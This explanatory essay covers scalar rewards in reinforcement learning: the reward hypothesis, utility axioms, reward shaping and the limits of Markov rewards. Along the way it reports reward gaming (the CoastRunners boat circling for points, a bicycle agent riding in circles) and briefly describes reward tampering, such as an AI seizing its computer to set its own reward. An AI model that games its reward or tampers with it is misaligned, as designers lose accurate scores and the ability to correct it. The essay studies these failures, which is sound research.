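# When a Single Reward Number Is Enough, and Why High-Dimensional AI Systems Game It

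## Rewards, proxies and what "dimension" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. After each action, or at the end of a task, the system receives a scalar reward, a single number that rates how well it is doing, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to increase its total future reward. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go, to control robots and, more recently, to turn language models into assistants that answer questions and write software. The designer has to know how to score the task but not how to do it. However, training responds only to the score, so a system can sometimes score highly without doing what the designer wanted.

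One natural explanation of these failures is that a single reward number is enough for small, well-understood problems but fails for large, "high-dimensional" ones. Whether this is true depends on what has many dimensions, which could be at least four different things.

### States, policies and visit counts

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard formal setting in detail. A state describes the situation at one moment. An action is something the system can do in that state, and the environment then moves to a new state. A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward.

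"A lot" needs a definition, because rewards arrive over time. The usual one is the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, and it favours quick results. With γ = 0.99, as Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. Since both the policy and the environment may involve chance, the quantity to maximize is the average, or expected, return, written J(π).

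There is a second way to write J, and much of the theory rests on it. Let F(s,a) be the policy's visit count for a state and an action: how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later occasions discounted. Then, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it,

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a)

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. A toy heater shows the formula at work. The room is cold or warm. Running the heater makes the room warm at the next step, and switching it off lets the room go cold. A warm room earns 1, running the heater costs 0.2, the room starts cold, and γ = 0.9. A policy that never switches the heater off has a visit count of 1 for "cold, on" and of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for "warm, on", so its return is 1 × (−0.2) + 9 × 0.8 = 7. A policy that heats only when the room is cold alternates between the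 two states. Its visit counts are about 5.26 for "cold, on" and 4.74 for "warm, off", and its return is about 3.7.

The return now separates the system's behaviour, which is all in F, from the objective, which is all in R. It is linear in the visit counts, and each reward is the weight on one of them. We can therefore picture a policy as a point in a space with one coordinate for every state-action pair, and a reward function as a direction in that space along which training is meant to move the point. Two policies with the same visit counts get the same return under any reward of this form. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the same object, also commonly called the "occupancy measure", but rescales it so that the entries add up to one.

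### The true reward and the proxy

The mathematics takes R as given, but in practice someone has to supply it. The true reward is the designer's objective, and hardly any designer can write it down in full. So the system trains on a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that the designer hopes will stand in for the true reward.

The best-known case of a proxy going wrong is a boat race that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim of the game, CoastRunners, to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of winning and trained a system to maximize the score. The resulting policy steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and turned it in a wide circle, knocking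 over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The learning algorithm worked correctly. The circling policy concentrates its visit counts on the few state-action pairs that give reward, as maximizing the formula above requires. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a result is a good sign for someone testing algorithms but a failure for someone who wants the task done. It attributes that failure to how the designer specified the task. The paper classes the targets as a "shaping" reward, which is given for intermediate steps to make learning easier, and notes that this reward changed which policy was best.

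Proxy gaming, which much of the literature calls "reward hacking", means raising the proxy reward in ways that fail to raise the true reward or that lower it. Specification gaming is a slightly broader term for satisfying the letter of a stated objective without achieving its purpose. The specification may include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. Authors differ over how bad the result must be to count as hacking. Liu and colleagues, following earlier work, say hacking occurs only when the trained policy earns less true reward than some reference policy. By that test, whether the boat is hacking depends on the reference policy, because it does worse than a human who finishes the race but perhaps no worse than an untrained system that never finishes either. Skalse and colleagues ask instead whether any change of policy could raise one reward while lowering the other.

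Reward tampering means interfering with whatever produces or stores the reward. The boat didn't do this, since the game really does award every point it scored. Krakovna and colleagues give the extreme case of an AI system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. Skalse and colleagues regard the border between tampering and exploiting a badly chosen reward as imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalize tampering if the description of the state included its effects. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a better-chosen score would have fixed the boat race but wouldn't help with a system that can overwrite the score.

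The general pattern has a name from economics. Goodhart's law, in the popular version, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart's original remark, from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, was narrower: an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse when somebody leans on it for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

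- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in the proxy.
- Extremal: very high proxy values occur in unusual conditions, where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: acting on the proxy breaks the causal link that made it informative.
- Adversarial: another party with different goals exploits the fact that the proxy is in use.

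The boat race looks mostly like a case of extremal Goodhart. Score and progress rise together while the boat follows the course, but in the lagoon it can score without making progress. Manheim and Garrabrant work with a single metric but note in a footnote that several metrics follow similar dynamics, so Goodhart's law may not be specific to single numbers.

### Where language models get their rewards

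For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model itself. The reward usually comes once, when the answer is complete, and has three main sources.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. That score then serves as the reward. Leading companies still use human comparisons. For example, Anthropic's system card for its 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. An AI judge, another language model with written instructions about what to look for, can replace the people and either pick the better answer or give a score itself. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker is often cheaper. It compares the final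 answer with a known one or runs the code against tests.

The practical handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends using a checker wherever a task allows one, because it returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. A reward model is an approximation, and a policy can find and exploit its errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious about checkers, since one that looks only at the final answer gives a sound derivation the same score as a lucky guess with invented working. The two positions are compatible because a checker can be accurate about what it checks without checking everything that matters.

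Training against a learned reward usually includes a restraint. The designer takes the model as it was before this stage of training, the reference model π₀, and maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the restraint. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt it is the sum, over all possible answers y, of π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero if the two models behave identically. If the reference model would give a certain answer one time in a hundred and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6; if the reference model already gave that answer half the time, it is only 0.7.

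KL divergence is therefore also a rough measure of optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a model has been optimized for proxy reward. It is rough because it measures how far the model has moved but not in which direction. A model that always gives an excellent rare answer may have moved as far as one that always gives a flattering rare answer. A KL term also doesn't always serve to limit reward-seeking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese language models, minimizes the divergence between one model and more than ten specialist models to merge the specialists' abilities.

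### Four senses of "dimension"

The survey by Wang and colleagues uses "high-dimensional" for both human objectives and the open-ended spaces in which large models operate, which makes the two meanings easy to confuse. It describes the reward as a lower-dimensional compression of the objectives. All of this may be right, but claims about what people want and claims about what a model can do need separate evidence.

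Value dimensions are the separate things the designer cares about, and coverage is the share of them that the proxy reward responds to. The number of dimensions depends on how finely they are divided, since "safe code" could count as one or twenty. The count is therefore never exact, but it is often clear that one task has more dimensions than another.

The behaviour space is the set of policies or outcomes the system could choose from. In the visit-count picture, its size is the number of state-action pairs, which is four for the toy heater. Language models have far larger behaviour spaces. The DeepSeek-V4 report mentions a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, which allows over 10⁵⁰⁰ different strings of 100 tokens.

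A third quantity is the number of inputs to the reward model. A thermometer supplies one input. A typical reward model for text is built on a language model and computes its score from the long list of internal numbers that the language model produces from the prompt and answer. With more inputs, the score can respond to more of what matters, but also to more irrelevant features.

Finally, representational freedom is the range of internal features and strategies with which a network can earn the same reward. Two networks can give the same answers in every training case, and so earn identical rewards, but compute those answers differently enough to give different answers in a new case.

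An ordinary thermostat is low on all four counts. It has one goal (keep the room near 20 degrees), two actions, one sensor and a one-line rule. Each count can rise alone. Suppose the household also comes to care about the heating bill, quiet nights and mould. There are now four value dimensions instead of one, and coverage has dropped from all to a quarter, although the device hasn't changed. Or suppose temperature is still the only concern, but the controller now sets thirty radiator valves with ten positions each. That makes 10³⁰ possible settings at every moment, still for a single value. An engineer could instead keep the on-off switch and score comfort with a network that reads a camera image, which raises only the number of reward inputs. Or the engineer could replace the one-line rule with a network of a million parameters that reads the same thermometer and works the same switch.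 Many parameter settings would switch the heater correctly at every temperature that occurred in training, but they may switch it differently at other temperatures.

A coding assistant built on a large language model is high-dimensional in some senses but can be low-dimensional in others. If a user wants a function that sorts a list, will run it only once and cares only that the output is right, there is one value dimension. If the reward comes from a test program that reports pass or fail, the reward has one input. The behaviour space and the representational freedom are still enormous. If the user also wants the code to be readable, secure and efficient, there are more value dimensions, even though the model and the tests haven't changed. Replacing the tests with a reward model that reads the whole program increases the number of reward inputs too. The behaviour space can also shrink on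 its own. If the assistant may only choose between two patches that a programmer has already written, it has two options per problem, but its network is as large as before.

Outside such thought experiments, the four quantities tend to grow together. Developers give larger networks more open-ended tasks, and people want more from those tasks and score them with more elaborate rewards. Developers often optimize larger systems harder as well. Optimization pressure is not a dimension in any of these senses, but it matters because a vast behaviour space does little harm if training barely explores it. So a finding that bigger systems game their rewards more would not show which factor is responsible. The question is which of these dimensions, if any, makes a single number fail. It could fail in two ways. A single number might be unable to express the goal at all, which the reward hypothesis denies,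 or it might be able to express the goal in principle while every number that people manage to specify or learn falls short.

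## The view that one number can express any coherent goal

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004. Sutton claims that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. One goal that no reward can express would refute this claim. Its defenders accept that goals are complicated but think the rule that produces the number can account for all the complications.

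### Reward as a source of intelligence

Sutton also co-wrote a later paper whose claim is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence, including perception, language and planning, can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimize hunger still has to recognize good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the location. AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and 0 until then, learned openings, tactics and endgames that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. Silver and colleagues conjecture that trial and error in a rich enough environment would produce general intelligence in the same way, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

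They argue that a single reward number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, trade-offs over time, and a preference for or against risk. People who can recognize what they want but can't define it can also supply the number directly, with a thumbs-up or a questionnaire. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute this view in *Scalar reward is not enough* and argue for rewards with several components. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that investors value the company at $5 billion.

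*Reward is enough* gives the example of an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and set up a corporation. Silver and colleagues conclude that intelligence may emerge under almost any reward. If they are right, a system's intelligence is no evidence that its designer chose the right reward, because an agent can be highly intelligent and still only collect pebbles. The reward hypothesis is the claim that matters for the designer, and it needs a different kind of argument.

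### From preferences to one utility number

That argument starts from a theorem about choice under uncertainty that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. Suppose a company is designing a driverless taxi to take passengers to the airport, a case adapted from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The taxi can't pick an outcome for certain. Each route is a lottery, with some chance that the passenger arrives on time, some chance of arriving late and some chance of missing the flight. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked when preferences among lotteries amount to maximizing the average of some number. The answer is that they must satisfy four axioms, which Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state much as follows, where A, B and C are any lotteries and p is a probability:

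- Completeness: the company prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent. It may find the two equally good, but it may not decline to compare them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out preferences that run in a circle.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble giving A with probability p, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A (for p above 0). If the company prefers the motorway to the back road, a 30 percent chance that the passenger cancels must not reverse the preference.
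- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then for some p the company is indifferent between B and a gamble giving A with probability p and C otherwise. This rules out an outcome so bad that no gain could justify even the smallest chance of it.

To construct the utility numbers, the company assigns 1 to the best outcome, arriving on time, and 0 to the worst, missing the flight. By continuity, some gamble between these two is exactly as good as arriving late for certain. If that gamble has a 90 percent chance of arriving on time, the utility of arriving late is 0.9. By independence, the company can replace lateness with this gamble in any lottery. So a route with even chances of arriving on time and arriving late has a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. A route that is never late but has a 3 percent chance of a missed flight has a utility of 0.97, so the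 company should prefer it. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and the company can rank all lotteries by that chance.

By the theorem, preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the average value of some utility function. Continuity is the axiom that makes a single number enough. Shakerinava and colleagues explain that without it, the other three axioms still guarantee a utility, but that utility may be a list of numbers in strict order of priority.

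The numbers have no meaning apart from the ranking. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing until we know which preferences it helps to express. Utility also doesn't have to be proportional to money or minutes. For example, a company can satisfy all four axioms and still prefer being ten minutes late for certain to an even chance of being on time or twenty minutes late.

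The usual argument for accepting the transitivity axiom is that someone who breaks it can be exploited. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently has C. They would pay a little to swap C for B, a little more to swap B for A, and more again to swap A for C, so they would pay three times to end up where they started. When a goal is offered as a counterexample because it breaks an axiom, defenders can also reply that the fault may lie in the goal and not in scalar reward. Defenders and those who think some goals need more than one number disagree mainly about whether this reply works for every axiom.

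Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists found that people's choices depart from this model of rationality. Bowling and colleagues respond that expressing a goal is different from how people behave when pursuing it, and that their result assumes goals that someone can express rationally. This seems a fair answer for an engineer who writes a specification. It helps less when the reward comes from human feedback, because the training data are people's choices, including any inconsistencies.

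### Rewards that add up over time

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a utility to a whole outcome, but reinforcement learning gives rewards step by step. Bowling and colleagues connect the two by treating histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, as the outcomes. A trivial way to turn utilities into rewards is to reward each step by the amount it changed the utility of the history so far. These rewards always add up to the right total, but computing them may require remembering everything since the start, which no real system could do for long. It is therefore more useful to ask when a reward can be "Markov", meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

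For this they need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be one step, an observation together with an action, and let t·A be the future A with that step put in front of it. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

for any two futures A and B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but by the same factor whatever the futures are, and it may not reverse their order. Someone who wants a different dinner from last night's breaks the axiom, unless the current observation includes a record of last night's dinner.

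The rest takes two lines. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. Call the utility of the single step its reward, r(t). The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

so the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of what follows. Applying the formula again to what follows, and so on, gives r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ and so on. If every γ is the same number below 1, this is the ordinary discounted return. If γ is 1 throughout, all rewards count equally, and a γ of 0 ends an episode. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if a reward and a discount of this form exist.

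Bowling and colleagues established the conditions under which the hypothesis holds but explicitly declined to affirm or refute it, although *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls it "axiomatically settled". They also had to choose what it means to prefer one policy to another when neither ever stops. They defined the better policy as the one whose histories are preferable from some point in time onwards. Abel and Ho consider this definition natural but only one of several options.

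Under this result, the preferences determine the discount, so the discount is part of the goal. An engineer who picks γ = 0.99 because training runs more smoothly that way is also deciding how much the future matters. The result also allows fewer changes to the numbers than the original theorem does. Doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged, but adding a constant to each step's reward can change it when episodes differ in length. For example, giving a taxi an extra point for every minute on the road may reward it for taking a longer route.

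### Speed and energy in one number

Suppose the taxi company cares about how long the trip takes and how much electricity it uses. The taxi can drive at three speeds. To combine these into one reward, the company needs an exchange rate, the amount of extra electricity it would use to save a minute. The reward is the negative of the energy used, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), minus the exchange rate times the minutes taken. The table gives the total reward for each trip at three exchange rates.

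| Trip | Minutes | Energy (kWh) | Reward at 0.1 kWh per minute | Reward at 0.25 | Reward at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30 | 2 | −5.0 | −9.5 | −32 |
| Normal | 24 | 3 | −5.4 | −9.0 | −27 |
| Fast | 20 | 5 | −7.0 | −10.0 | −25 |

No speed is best until the company fixes a rate, which then determines exactly one best speed in each column. Going from slow to normal saves six minutes for 1 kWh, which is worth it if a minute is worth more than a sixth of a kWh. Going from normal to fast saves four minutes for 2 kWh, which is worth it if a minute is worth more than half a kWh. The company can find its rate by asking break-even questions, as in the construction of utility. If it would spend at most 1 kWh to save four minutes, its rate is 0.25 kWh per minute.

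The single number loses information, but the loss doesn't affect the company's choice. At a rate of 0.25, a reward of −9 could mean 24 minutes and 3 kWh or 28 minutes and 2 kWh, and a company with that rate is indifferent between those two trips. The rate can also vary. A minute matters more when check-in is about to close, and the reward can reflect this as long as the observation includes the time.

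So a scalar reward can cover many value dimensions. The reward in this example covers two, and the same method works for twenty. The difficulty is in supplying the trade-off rates. Twenty dimensions need nineteen rates even if every rate is constant, and many more if the rates depend on circumstances.

### The designer's goal and the system's reward

In the simplest version of the theorem, the preferences and the reward belong to the same agent, which can compute the reward from what it observes. Bowling and colleagues call goals of this kind subjective. In most engineering, a designer has the goal and a separate system learns, and they call such goals objective. The theorem still holds if the designer's preferences are over histories of what the designer observes. The designer may observe things that the system does not. For example, a taxi company may read passengers' complaints that the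 car's sensors never register. The company computes the reward from its own records and sends the number to the system.

This version depends heavily on what the records include. If the company's logs leave out near misses, two policies that differ only in how often they nearly hit a cyclist produce identical logs. Any reward the company computes from those logs will be the same for both policies, however carefully it sets the exchange rates.

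Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for building the reward from preferences. It sorts every possible single step, and every step taken twice in a row, from worst to best. To place each one on the scale between the worst and the best, it finds the gamble between those two that is equally preferred, halving the range of probabilities each time. The utility of a single step, measured relative to the empty history, is its reward. Comparing the utility of a step with that of its repetition gives the discount, since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t) · r(t).

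For the toy heater, with its two room states and two actions, there are nine histories to rank, made up of four single steps, four repeated ones and the empty history. Sorting them takes around thirty comparisons. Finding seven break-even points to within a thousandth takes about ten questions each, so a hundred or so answers would be enough. Some of the questions are strange, because the axioms apply to all histories, including those the environment can never produce. The owner has to say how good it would be to run the heater in a cold room twice in a row, although a single step of heating always warms the room in this example.

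The procedure is efficient relative to the number of possible steps, but if each of a language model's observations contains the text so far, there are far more possible steps than anyone could answer questions about. The procedure also assumes that the designer already has a consistent answer to every question. The theorems show that a suitable reward number exists for any preferences that satisfy the axioms, but not that anyone can write it down or that a network could learn it from a feasible amount of data.

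### Adding hints without changing the goal

Even a designer who has the right reward may want to add shaping rewards, since a system rewarded only at the end of a long task may search for a long time before it gets any reward. As in the boat race, such additions can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle and four positions in a row, followed by a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. From the first position, the best policy is to ride straight to the goal, for a total of 97. If the designer adds 3 for every move forward from one position to the next, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives -1, so going forward and back earns 1. Repeating this forever earns more than any trip to the goal.

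Something similar happened in a real experiment from 1998, which Klassen quotes. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a system to ride a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for driving towards the goal without penalizing it for driving away. The system rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which added rewards are safe. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. For a move from s to s′ the designer adds

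γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. In Klassen's example the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. Moving forward still earns 2, but moving back now costs 4, so going forward and back loses 2, exactly as it did before any shaping. Every route from the first position to the goal gains the same 9 points in total, however it wanders.

The reason is a cancellation. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the added terms is

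γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

and each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With a discount below 1 and bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the system starts and not on what it does. Every policy's return from that starting point shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and a nearly best one stays nearly best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

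Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, a system that receives these additions learns just as it would if it had started with the potentials as its initial estimates of how good each state is. This is another way to see why the additions are harmless, since they change where learning begins without changing the goal.

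If the boat race had used a potential-based reward, with the boat's progress along the course as the potential, circling in the lagoon would have gained nothing, because each return to an earlier position would have cancelled the gain from leaving it. But the theorem guarantees only that the added term won't change which policies are optimal. If the original reward is a bad proxy, potential-based shaping preserves the policy that games it.

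### When one number is enough

These results let us state conditions under which a scalar reward is a sufficient objective. Only the first comes directly from the axioms. The others concern whether the designer has found the right reward and can deliver it.

1. The designer's preferences are complete and consistent. They satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the axiom about time holds once the observation contains enough of the past.
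2. The designer knows the trade-offs between different concerns, between now and later, and between safe and risky options, in every situation the system might reach.
3. The reward is the goal itself. It is the true reward and not a proxy that has merely gone along with it so far.
4. The system cannot tamper with the reward or falsify the records behind it.

The fourth condition is assumed in the mathematics, where the reward is a fixed function, but in a real machine some physical device has to compute the number. Silver and colleagues place the reward signal in the environment, outside the agent, but the agent's actions affect the environment.

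Go comes close to meeting all four conditions because its rules define winning and a program can check the result. For a kitchen robot, Silver and colleagues suggest measuring cleanliness by occasional human inspection. This is a proxy, so the robot could raise its score by cleaning only where the inspector looks.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reward can violate them and still work. A thermostat responds to the temperature at one point on a wall, which is only a proxy for the comfort of the people in the room, but they are comfortable most of the time. The conditions also apply only to the objective, since training may fail to find the best policy even for a perfect reward.

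## The view that some goals do not fit into one number

Critics argue that people can think clearly and still hold preferences that violate the axioms behind scalar reward. If so, a scalar reward cannot express some goals, even when the designer knows exactly what they want and makes no mistake in writing it down.

### The limits of a weighted sum

Silver and colleagues argued that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighting restricts which compromises a system can find. Suppose the driverless taxi now has a less efficient normal speed. A slow trip still takes 30 minutes and 2 kWh and a fast one 20 minutes and 5 kWh, but a normal one takes 24 minutes and 4 kWh. The normal speed is a reasonable compromise, since neither of the others beats it on both time and energy. It scores higher than slow only if a minute is worth more than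 a third of a kWh, and higher than fast only if a minute is worth less than a quarter of a kWh. No exchange rate meets both conditions, so no weighted sum selects the normal speed.

If the taxi drives fast on 60 percent of trips and slowly on the rest, it averages 24 minutes and 3.8 kWh, which is better than always driving at normal speed. A company that cares only about averages therefore loses nothing by giving up normal speed. A company that cares about each passenger's trip may still want normal speed, and can get it by dropping the fixed exchange rate. For example, it could subtract 1 point per kWh and 1 point for every minute beyond 25. Slow driving then scores −7, normal −4 and fast −5. This score is still a single number, so the objection applies more to fixed weights than to scalar reward.

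Strict priorities are a harder case. Suppose the company ranks policies by expected injuries and looks at speed only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar can represent such a "lexicographic" ordering. Whatever finite penalty the company sets for an injury, some risk of injury will be small enough to accept in order to save a minute. If the penalty for one injury equals the penalty for a million minutes of travel, the taxi will accept an extra one-in-two-million chance of injury to arrive a minute sooner. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises the same worry about language models, where a high enough score for helpfulness can offset a severe safety violation. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, want shutdown instructions to outrank any task, however valuable.

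But a taxi that gave strict priority to avoiding injuries would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. Most companies probably want a very large but finite penalty for injuries. If the system can choose among only finitely many policies, a large enough finite penalty reproduces the strict ordering exactly, although the designer has to know how large is enough.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects only for reproduction, but the animals it produces have separate drives for food, water, social contact and avoiding pain. Parts of the human brain may convert these drives to something like a common scale, but their weights change with context, so food counts for more when an animal is hungry. This is weak evidence against scalar reward, because a scalar reward can also use changing weights as long as the state includes hunger.

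### Values with no exchange rate

Some critics doubt that a rate of exchange between goals always exists. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale. Examples may include happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast. The completeness axiom requires a ranking of every pair, so anyone who writes down a reward function assumes that such pairs can be compared.

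Being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equally good. Suppose a town council can't say whether a new library or a new park would be better. Someone then offers an extra £100 for the library. If the two plans had been equally good, the extra money would make the library better, so if the council still can't say, they were not equally good. Giving each plan a single score can't represent this. The library with the extra £100 must score higher than the library without it, so the park can't tie with both and must rank above or below at least one of them.

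The council still has to build something, so a defender of scalar reward can suggest using any set of scores consistent with the comparisons the council does make. This is workable, but the scores also imply a judgement about options the council did not compare, and a system trained on them will apply that judgement every time.

This problem arises when companies collect human comparisons to train language models. Benavoli and colleagues note that annotators usually have to pick one of two answers and cannot say that the answers are incomparable. An annotator who finds them incomparable may choose at random and reverse the choice another day. They prove that such choices make the annotator appear less than fully rational to a system that learns from them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that annotators hold incompatible values, which a single reward model has to put on a common scale.

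### A two-state goal that no reward can express

Someone could reply that a designer with incomparable values hasn't decided what they want. But some goals are precise and still can't be expressed by a standard reward, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They define a task, in its simplest form, as a set of acceptable policies. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, expresses the task if it makes all of those policies optimal and no others. No Markov reward can do this for the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

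The toy heater shows why. Suppose its owner wants to get rid of the thermometer, so the heater has to follow a rule that ignores the temperature. "Always off" and "always on" are equally acceptable. The two remaining rules are not. "Keep" leaves the heater off in a cold room and on in a warm one, so the room stays as it was. "Flip" does the opposite, so the room changes at every step. Let the room start cold or warm with equal probability, and let γ = 0.5. The visit counts are then:

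| Rule | Cold, off | Cold, on | Warm, off | Warm, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always on | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Keep | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the rows for "always off" and "always on" gives 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. So does adding one and a half times "keep" to half of "flip". Because the return is linear in the visit counts, the returns must obey the same equation, whatever the rewards are:

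J(always off) + J(always on) = 1.5 · J(keep) + 0.5 · J(flip)

If some reward placed both acceptable rules above both of the others, the left side would be more than twice the return of the better unacceptable rule. The right side can't be more than twice that return, so no such reward exists. Abel and colleagues prove the same result for the opposite case, in which the system must act differently in the two states, and show that changing the discount or the dynamics doesn't help.

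Skalse and colleagues counted the rankings that rewards can produce in the same two-state problem. There are 24 ways to rank the four rules without ties, and rewards can produce only 12 of them. The equation rules out the rest because it requires the average return of the two "always" rules to lie three quarters of the way from "flip" to "keep". Eight of the excluded rankings put both "always" rules above, or both below, "keep" and "flip", so the average cannot fall between "flip" and "keep". The other four put the average less than halfway from "flip" to "keep". One example, from worst to best, is "always off", "flip", "always on", "keep".

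This failure doesn't require many dimensions. The heater has two states and two actions, and the owner can state the goal in one sentence. The failure also differs from proxy gaming because no reward matches the goal, so the problem exists before any training. In the boat race, by contrast, a reward for finishing quickly would have been easy to write.

To see how common such goals are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward, and the share of such sets rose as the policies within a set became less alike. But people don't choose their goals at random, so these shares are poor evidence of how often a real designer would face this problem.

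The heater's owner can also avoid the problem easily by picking one of the two acceptable rules. Skalse and colleagues show that a designer can make any single policy optimal by giving a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others. For the heater, penalizing "on" makes "always off" the best rule. The owner gives up only the option of letting the system settle on either rule. In a larger problem, however, the designer would need to know the right action in every state, which would leave the system little to learn.

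### Several objectives, risk and possibility

A reward also needs to rank imperfect policies correctly, because training may never reach the optimal one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a reward can rank all policies in the designer's order. They find that it usually can't when the goal has several objectives, calls for caution about risk, or concerns what the system could do.

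They prove that when each objective has its own return, a single Markov reward can match the designer's ranking only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of the returns. This excludes strict priorities. Except in degenerate cases, it also excludes maximizing one objective subject to a minimum level of another, and maximizing whichever objective is doing worst. For example, suppose a hospital robot has one dose of a medicine for two patients in equal need, and the hospital ranks policies by the expected benefit to the worse-off patient. Giving the dose to either patient scores zero, because the other gets nothing. Tossing a coin gives each an expected half dose, so the hospital prefers it. But under any scalar reward, the coin toss is worth the average of the two outcomes, so it can't be worth more than both.

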